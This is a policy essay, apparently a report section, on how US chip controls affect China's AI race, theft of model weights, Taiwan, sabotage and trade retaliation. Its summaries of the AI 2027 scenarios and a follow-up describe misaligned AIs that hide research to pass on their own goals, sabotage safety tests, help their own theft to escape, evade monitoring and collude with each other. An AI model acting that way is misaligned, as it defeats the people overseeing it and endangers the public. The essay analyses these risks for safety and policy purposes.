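The behaviour of Chinese companies is more informative. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six of them of distilling American models. A company with a model's weights could run the model itself and collect as many answers as its chips allowed, without anyone blocking its accounts, so the six probably did not have the weights of the models they are accused of distilling. Chinese intelligence agencies could still have a stolen model they have not shared, but that would do little to help China's AI companies catch up.

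Dean also reports that most respondents to a poll at AI security workshops expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than other security professionals. But Dean's forecast doesn't depend on the poll alone, since at least one powerful state badly wants these models and the companies that hold them cannot reliably stop a state from stealing them.

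### Whether China needs to steal a model

For now, China has easier ways to stay close to the United States in AI than stealing weights. Distillation requires no spies, and Beijing would have no single incident to deny. The American agencies say it has made development significantly faster and cheaper for the Chinese companies that use it. China can also build on its own published models. Researchers credit those models with narrowing the gap, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

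A Chinese model already seems to have matched the hacking skills of an American model that its developer had restricted. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, covers Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an openly published model from Zhipu. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of September it was reporting similar hacking skills in GLM-5.3. If Anthropic is right, restricting Mythos gave the United States less than half a year's advantage in hacking. Whatever its stake in the debate over chips, Anthropic is unlikely to exaggerate how quickly a competitor matched its model.

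This makes theft less urgent than in the story, where DeepCent seems to have no other way to catch up. If the Chinese government expects to match an American model within months by legal or semi-legal means, it has less reason to risk an international crisis by stealing the model. It may also prefer to save its best chance at theft for a more important model.

That could change if American companies begin to keep their best models for internal research, where China can't distill them. A delay of several months would also put China at a much greater disadvantage if such a model were speeding up research on its successor. The case for theft in *AI 2027* thus depends on AI doing a large part of AI research, as well as on a shortage of chips. If American labs reach that stage, China will have a stronger motive to steal weights even if the chip controls stay the same.

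Chip controls give China more reason to steal AI secrets, but it would probably try even without them. In AI 2027, Chinese spies are already taking OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets when China's leadership starts to consider stealing the weights, and those secrets would help any competitor. The chip shortage makes a finished model more valuable to China, because a country with plenty of chips could train its own.

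### The effect on safety

The theft makes everyone less safe mainly by shortening the American lead. According to Dean, China is about six months behind until it steals Agent-2. By autumn 2027 the gap is only two months, which becomes the main argument against pausing Agent-4. With a lead of six months or more, OpenBrain would have found it much easier to stop and investigate.

RAND points out that a thief can also run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Any hidden faults remain, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe all of Agent-4's predecessors as misaligned, so when DeepCent trains Agent-2 further, it is building on a model whose goals its original developers failed to control. If OpenBrain later discovers a fault, it has no reason to tell DeepCent how to fix it.

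### Better security or fewer chips

Security against theft would have protected most of that six-month lead. In *AI 2027*, Washington tightens the chip controls in August 2027, six months after the theft. By November DeepCent has fallen only one month further behind, and its existing chip shortage would have caused some of that. Preventing the theft would have kept DeepCent about four months further behind from the start. Chip controls take time to affect a rival that already has a powerful model, and events in the scenario move very quickly.

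The existing chip controls still limit what China can do with a stolen model. They are a large part of the reason DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace after the theft. If China had had as many chips as OpenBrain, one theft might have made the two projects equal. But tightening the controls while security stays at level 3 makes a theft more valuable to China without making it harder.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* urges the government to help companies protect unreleased models. Dean expects that a top-priority government effort could take a company from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months, but the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says level 5 could take five years of research and development. Even on Dean's shorter estimate, a company that started in December 2026 would not reach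 level 5 until the end of 2027, well after the theft in the story.

Work on level 5 has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is the first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. Companies have been slower to accept the trade-offs. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that their security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. A company that accepts slower research while its American competitors do not may lose customers long before anyone steals its weights, so it has good reason to wait until a government requires the same of everyone.

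Protecting methods as well as weights would be even harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the highest levels of protection would require closed-off facilities, government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps government help. They consider the lower levels practical for companies now. A company could therefore protect its weights best and accept that some ideas will leak, which would still prevent a sudden jump like the one DeepCent makes with Agent-2.

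*AI 2027* illustrates how strict security can make AI less safe. After the theft, OpenBrain's new clearance rules push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they will become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't learn about the new models, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with it only before releasing them to the public. By September, partly because Chinese infiltration is such a serious risk, OpenBrain has put Agent-4, a misaligned model, in charge of its cybersecurity, including the protection of the computers Agent-4 runs on.

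A government that requires strong protection for the weights could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving outside safety researchers secure access to the models and protecting employees who report problems to a regulator. Controlling what China does instead of stealing the weights would be harder. In August 2027, after OpenBrain has made another theft much more difficult, the doves in China's leadership still want to attempt one, while the hawks want to act against Taiwan.

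## Racing on from behind

China can also keep competing by making more of its own chips and using each one more efficiently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a similar response in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that the Chinese Communist Party would make an all-out effort to get there first once it grasped AGI's importance. He argued that China could already make chips good enough for AI, though at a higher cost, and that it could build power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.

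Aschenbrenner also argued that in a close race nobody would have time to deal with the dangers of superintelligence, so safety could depend on whether the American lead was two years or two months. On that view, denying China chips makes AI safer because it gives the leader time. The opposite worry is that it makes the follower reckless, because a country short of chips would fall further behind if it slowed down. *AI 2027* depicts both effects.

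### Chinese chips in place of American ones

Tencent and Alibaba reported their quarterly results in November 2026, the same week that Washington restricted rented chips, so their executives had to tell investors how the rule would affect them. In *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Martin Lau, the president, said that the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, would now take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back in China."

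Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected growth in cloud revenue to slow to between 30 and 45 per cent, then return to 50 per cent or more by 2028. He is counting on T-Head, the company's chip division, to increase production in 2027 or 2028. In September, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, he called T-Head's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. In November he said T-Head's current chips could already train "ultra-large-scale" models.

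Executives on an earnings call want to reassure investors, so Lau's admission of a delay is more convincing than Wu's praise for his own chips. Alibaba has reportedly been training its flagship models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which it would have little reason to do if T-Head could supply enough chips of the same quality. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, agrees that the controls are delaying Chinese models, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

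Tencent's capital expenditure in the July–September quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier, and Alibaba's rose 60 per cent to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Together they spent about $20 billion, roughly an eighth of what America's four largest cloud companies have announced plans to spend in an average quarter of 2026. The increases came before the November rule, so they were not a response to it. The spending looks like a serious attempt to keep up, but not yet like the national mobilisation that Aschenbrenner expected.

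Better algorithms can replace some of the missing chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and they cite DeepSeek's V3 as an example of brilliant researchers making up for a shortage of chips. In their scenario, China can no longer rely on having cleverer people by the end of 2027, because AIs do all the research in both countries.

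Anthropic is more dismissive, calling algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If so, the country with more chips should find more improvements, yet Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the compute. Distillation and American chips explain part of this. Published research explains some of the rest, because even labs that follow the rules can use it to keep up with fewer resources than the leaders need.

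### How far behind Chinese models are

Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report that puts China's openly published models four months behind the best American ones. The article adds that the Chinese models still lag on some tests but are far cheaper to use.

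These two figures are closer than they look. Mozilla's estimate covers models that people can use, while Kokotajlo and colleagues try to include models that American companies have but have not released. They note that DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for several months. They also expect companies to hold new models for a few months before release. If American companies do this and Chinese companies release their models at once, a public gap of four months means a real gap of six or seven. Chinese labs also hold models back, so the real gap should be smaller than that. The forecast of six months has held up well either way.

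China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) measures the gap by performance instead. The state-owned newspaper reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals, the smallest difference on record, and that more Chinese developers were now matching DeepSeek's advances. A percentage like this is hard to convert into time. When the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, models 3 points apart can still differ greatly on harder work.

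All these figures describe what Chinese labs achieved while they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Moonshot also warned that the time between its major releases could double. But even a nine-month gap is shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. To produce that lead, the controls would have to slow Chinese labs considerably more than Ahmed's pessimistic estimate.

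### Whether either country is racing to AGI

A country that is behind in AI is not necessarily in a race. China's government has limited imports of the H200, which suggests that it is not racing to AGI. The US government's decision to license the chip for sale to China suggests that it is not racing either. If it had believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other, it probably would not have let its rival buy the chips.

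China's plans put everyday use of AI first, and the American government has no AGI project of its own. American companies are trying to build AGI, but they compete mainly with each other for customers and investors. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay well ahead, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. Anthropic expects the contest to continue.

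If this is right, American fears of a race with China could cause one. An American company that hurries because it thinks China is hurrying gives Chinese hawks an argument for China to hurry too. In *AI 2027*, hawks like these persuade the General Secretary to join the race.

But the argument is weaker for companies than for governments. DeepSeek's founder is committed to AGI, as several American companies are. Governments can also change their minds, as Washington did about rented chips. And because a decision about safety depends on what the people making it believe, OpenBrain's committee would feel the same pressure to continue even if DeepCent were much further behind than American intelligence thought.

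### What the leader does with its lead

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain's committee must decide in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4, which some researchers suspect is working against them. These researchers want to end all internal use of it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise that would add more safety training and closer monitoring but let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

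In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, under heavy public pressure. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker AIs can check for lies. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and catch them contradicting each other. Agent-4 had been hiding a great deal that it had learned about how AI systems work internally, so that it could give the next model its own goals instead of OpenBrain's.

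OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which does its reasoning in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so it cannot plan much without someone noticing. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, the researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, whose goals are the ones they intended. The safer models cost OpenBrain its lead for a while, as the two projects' progress multipliers show:

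| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 |
| End of 2027, with Safer-1 | About 20 | Similar |
| February 2028, with Safer-3 | 200 | 150 |

OpenBrain recovers because it gets more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much compute as DeepCent. American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project, at first by about 25 per cent and later by 40. Even so, OpenBrain regains its lead only slowly, and its relative lead is smaller in February than it was in August.

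The scenario supports the view that denying China compute leaves time for safety, but OpenBrain used up its two-month lead before it had an aligned model. Because it had more chips, it was able to pull ahead again after DeepCent drew level. If China had had 25 per cent of the world's compute instead of 10, the merged American project would have had only twice as much as its rival, and American leaders might not have risked a pause.

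In the race ending, the committee has the same lead and the same evidence, but votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits the document that sets out how it should behave, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. By November OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has grown by a month, to three months, but neither OpenBrain nor the White House spends any of the extra month on safety. The committee sees this as "the decisive moment to beat China" and gives the next model more control.

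Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both votes, so the endings aren't evidence of how a real committee would choose. They do show that a lead allows a company to be careful but doesn't ensure that it will be. Fear of losing a small lead can discourage caution, and so can winning with a growing one.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". That lead is four to eight times as long as OpenBrain's repair took, but if it is still growing, American labs aren't using it to slow down. They might do a lot of safety work alongside their other research, and Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies time to set rules. But Anthropic doesn't describe any lab delaying a stronger model to make it safer.

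Competition within the United States is another obstacle. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the original story by giving OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind, but OpenBrain still believes it cannot slow down because it would lose to the other two. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4 to 9 per cent only after a model it released removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, killing four patients. In the original story, OpenBrain spends 3 per cent on alignment.

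Several American companies are so close together that, even if China were held back by another six months, none of them could slow down for six months without falling behind the others. They would need some way to slow down together. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the President provides one by merging OpenBrain's compute into Elaris, and the combined company devotes 20 per cent of the compute to alignment and control.

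### What the follower does about its own AI

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. It has just watched OpenBrain lose its lead by rebuilding a model from an older one, and it cannot risk doing the same against a rival with five times its compute. It therefore looks for a quick method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. China's leaders give in to what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "wishful thinking" and order DeepCent to adopt one that seems sound to everyone in the room.

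DeepCent-2 is misaligned, but nobody in China finds out. By June 2028 it advises the government and is part of the military. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer to prove this if they can examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security at those data centres for some time, so it could have sabotaged the tests. It later betrays China's leaders in a secret deal with the American AI.

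Here the shortage of chips makes China less careful. OpenBrain's advantage in chips lets it recover, and also makes DeepCent afraid to pause. But chips are not the only cause. DeepCent has even less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had in August, with about ten researchers on the problem, and extra chips would not have given it people who could tell a good method from a bad one. OpenBrain, which has plenty of chips, does much the same thing in the race ending, accepting a few quick fixes because they make the warning signs go away.

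The risk probably does not rise steadily as China's chip shortage gets worse. If China were level with the United States, it could pause for a month or two and still hope to win. If it were years behind, it might give up on the largest models, and any misaligned AI it did build would be weaker. DeepCent may be in the most dangerous position, where it can still hope to win but only if it doesn't pause. Chip controls that leave China in this position could therefore be worse for safety than either stricter controls or none, though nobody knows how strict those controls would be.

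China is no more careful in the AI Futures Project's scenario. DeepCent turns the stolen Agent-2 into a model called Deep-1, and by October 2027 Deep-1 handles DeepCent's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. China then steals Agent-4, which secretly helps with the theft so that it can escape from OpenBrain. DeepCent's staff give Deep-1 a copy of Agent-4 to study and tell it to watch out for American tricks. But Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it gets around the staff's monitoring and forms an alliance with Agent-4.

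The alliance puts China in the lead in early November, even though it has far less compute. The United States narrowly recovers the lead by December, and the crisis ends in a treaty. China takes one important precaution during this period. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 when American tests suggest that the model is probably misaligned. The freeze does little to slow DeepCent, since its own model is almost as capable by then. DeepCent keeps using that model, and Chinese experts even rely on it to interpret the American test results.

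This scenario gives less support to the idea that a chip shortage causes recklessness. DeepCent leaves Deep-1 in charge both while the company is behind and after it takes the lead. Its mistake is to trust an AI that its staff can no longer check, and OpenBrain makes the same mistake with Agent-4. A project with more chips can make that mistake too, and perhaps sooner, because its AI is the first to become too capable for staff to check.

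### Safety testing at Chinese labs

Real Chinese labs do less safety testing than American ones, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic reports that as of 2025, none of 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed testing whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 found that it failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than the leading American models. Anthropic wants tighter controls on these labs, but others assessed Kimi, and government testers had earlier found a similar weakness in a DeepSeek model.

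The US and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic says that a growing number of researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles are worried too, but that this has not yet led to safety practices on a par with those of American labs.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for most of the weaknesses in Chinese labs' safety work. Publishing test results takes almost no compute, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes little compared with building the model. The complaint that export controls force Chinese labs to cut corners applies only to the more compute-intensive tests. Relaxing or tightening the controls would therefore probably have little effect on Chinese safety testing.

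This record also has limited relevance to what goes wrong at DeepCent. Refusal tests measure whether a person can misuse a model, but DeepCent's model hides its goals, and such a model might refuse every dangerous request. Finding hidden goals takes different skills, and OpenBrain needed dozens of outside experts and another three months to get a model it could trust. A lab with little experience of the simpler tests would probably find this even harder, but the published results cannot show how much harder.

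### Slowing down with a rival behind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American labs to slow down somewhat whatever the risk from China, but he argues that the United States can pace itself only if something slows China too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If Chinese models are four months behind and keep improving at their usual rate, one wait would use up half to three-quarters of the American lead, and a second would use up all or nearly all of the rest. A 12-month lead would leave time for four to six waits.

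That calculation assumes that China keeps improving at the same rate while American labs wait, and it might not. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the gap today matters less than how large it would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, research help from American models, and AI training exercises bought from American suppliers.

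The part of China's progress that comes from the United States would partly slow down if American progress did. If American labs stopped releasing stronger models for three months, Chinese companies would have no stronger answers to copy. They could still learn more from the models already on sale and catch up somewhat, but probably more slowly than the simple calculation suggests. Waiting is therefore safer for the United States the more China depends on copying.

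tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible, and they think distillation deserves the most attention because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to stop. Blocking it has another advantage over denying chips, since it gives China much less reason to build a chip industry of its own. Lau expects the chip controls to "speed up" that industry. If he is right, tighter controls would make an American pause safer over the next year or two, and riskier later on, once China could keep advancing without American chips.

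## Blockade, sabotage and trade retaliation

A country that can't get more chips can try to reduce its rival's supply. If only the ratio between two countries' compute matters, halving the rival's total helps as much as doubling your own. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders therefore consider action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of America's AI chips, while the United States hacks DeepCent and plans strikes on Chinese data centres. Trade retaliation plays almost no part in the story, although in reality China has used it more than any other form of coercion.

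### Taiwan in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, Chinese Communist Party members first discuss blockading or invading Taiwan in mid-2026. After China steals Agent-2, an American AI model, in February 2027, China and the United States both move forces around the island to show that they are serious. In August, hawks in Beijing again call for action against Taiwan because TSMC still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips.

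The danger of war is greatest in the slowdown ending. By December 2027 OpenBrain has taken over its American rivals' chips, and China fears that it will never catch up. It wants both countries to slow down, and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway, so in their account the chip shortage affects the timing of a war more than the motive. China does not attack in either ending.

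A blockade in August 2027 would probably have come too late to decide the race, because it would stop new chips from leaving Taiwan without affecting those already in American data centres. The CDZ's 5 million H100-equivalents are 60 per cent of China's total, so China has about 8 million, compared with about 58 million for American companies. Even if American companies never got another chip, Huawei would need about 50 years to make up the difference at a million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what Epoch AI expects it to manage without foreign memory. At the 12 to 18 million a year in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, it would still need three or four years, whereas OpenBrain has superintelligence within months in the story.

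A blockade in mid-2026, when the idea is first discussed, would have done much more damage. The world's stock of AI chips grows from about 25 million H100-equivalents then to more than 80 million in August 2027, so about 70 per cent of the chips in use during the crisis were added after that discussion. A Chinese leader who expected the crisis would have had good reason to act early, which makes the 2026 discussion more dangerous than it appears in the story.

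China would also lose some of its own chip supply, since TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent and import. Seizing TSMC's factories probably wouldn't restore that supply, because they run on ASML's machines and the Netherlands would be unlikely to let ASML keep supplying parts and maintenance to occupied Taiwan.

### Sabotage and strikes

In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. Part of the delay comes from DeepCent having to check each dataset many times in case the Americans have planted something in it that would spoil the model. By February 2028, American AI agents are also looking for ways to disrupt the CDZ's outside supplies, such as chips and electricity.

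China could do the same to American projects, and it could try to turn the American public against them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that hostile states could inflame local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that supply them. In *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI. They add to the public backlash over Agent-4, and that backlash helps bring about the vote to slow down in the more hopeful ending. The bots are only a secondary cause, since the leaked warning about Agent-4 was true. Even so, China gets an American slowdown and loses far less than it would by mounting a blockade.

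In the October 2027 section of AI 2027, OpenBrain staff who oppose a pause argue that protecting the American lead by sabotage would probably require physical strikes, which they consider extreme and unlikely.

In AI 2027, China's pooled chips are easier to attack than OpenBrain's data centres, which are spread across the United States. China would find it much harder to destroy those data centres than to cut off their supply of new chips, so its hawks think first of Taiwan, where most of the chips are made.

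### The theory of mutual sabotage

To explain why China might go to war, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. Their theory, "mutual assured AI malfunction" or MAIM, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. It has three steps:

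1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower all the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody.
2. Other states' survival is at risk in both cases, so they would sabotage the project first, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, by destroying its data centres.
3. Every government knows this, so none dares to try for dominance.

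Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that the report also recommends staying competitive and keeping advanced chips from spreading. If Washington applies those recommendations to China, they conflict with the deterrence theory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Chip controls effective enough to create such a disadvantage would also give China its reason to attack.

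Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, which would leave no obvious moment to attack. A government might wait too long for proof, or it could act on a mistaken suspicion and start a war.

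Governments may not know how advanced a rival's AI is, either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory's proponents acknowledge. In *AI 2027*, for example, China loses its last spy at OpenBrain a month before Agent-4 is running, just when, under the theory, it most needs to know whether to act.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Similarly, the CDZ withstands the first cyberattacks, and six months later the White House wants a plan for strikes. Security strong enough to stop China from stealing American models could likewise leave Beijing with only violent ways to stop an American project.

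AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers critics who call threats of sabotage coercive by describing sabotage as self-defence against a rival seeking total power. It predicts that international norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. This argument may justify the threat, but it doesn't help a government tell when a rival has started to seek total power.

Deterrence also fails in the slowdown ending. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI advises the President that racing ahead could lead to war, possibly nuclear war, and China is already making vague threats. He races ahead anyway, reasoning that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two countries can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

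### China's export controls

In reality, China has retaliated mostly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, weapons and advanced machinery. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, some of them essential for the magnets in cars and missiles, and carmakers soon ran short. When the United States agreed in July to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over magnets.

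That October, after the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China went further by claiming authority over some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology. It also planned to review the use of rare earths in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and both governments suspended their October measures for a year.

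These episodes are the best evidence that coercion can win China some relief from American controls. But pressure over minerals may not have been the only reason American policy on the H20 changed, because Nvidia was also lobbying hard and the US government later took a share of the revenue.

China has also retaliated against American measures other than chip controls. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports, banned six American entities from doing business in China and began a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). It was responding to restrictions by the American telecoms regulator and to sanctions over Xinjiang. The commerce ministry called its measures "overall restrained".

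On 16 October 2026, a month before Washington restricted rented chips, Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the draft would ban 14 of them outright and require licences for the other 26. The licensed group includes:

- models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models in the world's top ten on public tests
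- designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below
- the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster

Foreign customers could still use even the restricted models through apps or over the internet. Companies already have to register before exporting a technology on the list, but the rest was still a draft in late October.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. The draft does look meant more to protect Chinese know-how than to hurt American AI companies, which already have strong models and better chips. Minerals give China more leverage because American manufacturers can't quickly replace them.

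### After the November threat

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry would take the countermeasures it threatened over rented chips only if the US side insisted "on going its own way". Beijing had an easy countermeasure available because its one-year suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium and the other minerals was due to end on 27 November. The ban would have come back if Beijing had done nothing.

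Beijing instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Beijing announced the extension on 24 November, five days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". By early December Beijing had apparently taken no countermeasure against the rule itself.

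Beijing may prefer to bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions within the Trump administration, which gives them a reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. The short extension also preserves the threat of the mineral ban. It runs out after the 10 January deadline for extending the trade truce, but before mid-February, when data centre operators with Chinese customers need their licences. If the talks fail, Beijing can let the ban return before the American rule has its full effect.

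### Why the scenarios leave out trade

*AI 2027* omits Chinese retaliation through mineral export controls, partly because of timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the forecast on 3 April 2025, the day before China announced export licensing for rare earths. But Beijing had already restricted gallium and germanium exports, so the forecast could have included this kind of retaliation.

AI 2027 also moves too fast for trade retaliation to have much effect. Mineral shortages take weeks or months to close factories, and governments then need time to negotiate. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. An American government that believed it was weeks from superintelligence would probably tolerate idle car factories. Trade pressure works better when AI advances slowly or when American leaders don't believe that the first country to build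 superintelligence will dominate.

Trade retaliation also makes a scenario harder to write. Most of the scenarios set American chip policy first and then depict China's response, but if China can trade rare earths for chips, its response changes that policy. Rhodium Group accounts for this by expecting that fear of retaliation will keep Washington from committing to strict controls.

By leaving out trade retaliation, AI 2027 makes war look more likely than it should. In the scenario's August 2027 debate, China's leaders consider only another theft of model weights or action against Taiwan. The real Chinese government has several options between those two and has used them repeatedly. A more realistic debate would include a proposal to cut off rare earths first.

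### Whether chip denial makes a war over Taiwan more likely

Many analysts call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war that stopped its factories would hurt China along with everyone else. Denying China AI chips weakens this deterrent. By ChinaTalk's count, imported, smuggled and rented chips made up about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, and TSMC made most of those chips. If Washington cut off all three sources, China would lose much less AI compute by attacking Taiwan, while the United States would lose as much as before.

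Fear of falling behind could also push China towards war. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make nuclear weapons useless, because a defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race badly and still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have less reason to start a war to avoid losing.

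But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if those beliefs are wrong. For now, Chinese beliefs seem reassuring. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, not a moment of decisive defeat.

Chip denial probably makes a war somewhat more likely, mainly by reducing what China would lose in one. The effect is likely to be small while Chinese leaders expect a long contest over AI. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and the military risks and economic damage of a war would matter far more to its decision than access to Nvidia's chips. The effect could be larger if the United States seemed close to a decisive lead and strict controls had already cut China off from TSMC's chips.

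### War, lost chips and decisions left to AI

Trade retaliation is the least dangerous of these responses, since a government can reverse it and nobody has to fire a weapon. China's new export list might even help with safety, because companies would need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model, which would give Beijing a legal means of stopping a dangerous release. Beijing does not seem to plan to block many releases, since Token Runner reports that new open models would qualify for automatic licensing.

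Losing Taiwan's chip factories would slow AI development almost everywhere. In peacetime, developers might use some of that delay for safety research, but a war would make this much less likely because governments would want companies' existing chips for weapons, intelligence and cyberdefence. The United States and China would also be less likely to warn each other about a misaligned model or to trust such a warning.

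Even secret sabotage carries a risk. Both sides put AI in charge of security because they have to watch for attacks that move too fast for people to follow. OpenBrain uses Agent-4, which turns out to be a greater threat than the attackers. Attackers may also be hard to identify, as Mueller notes, so a government could blame a foreign power for damage caused by its own misaligned AI.

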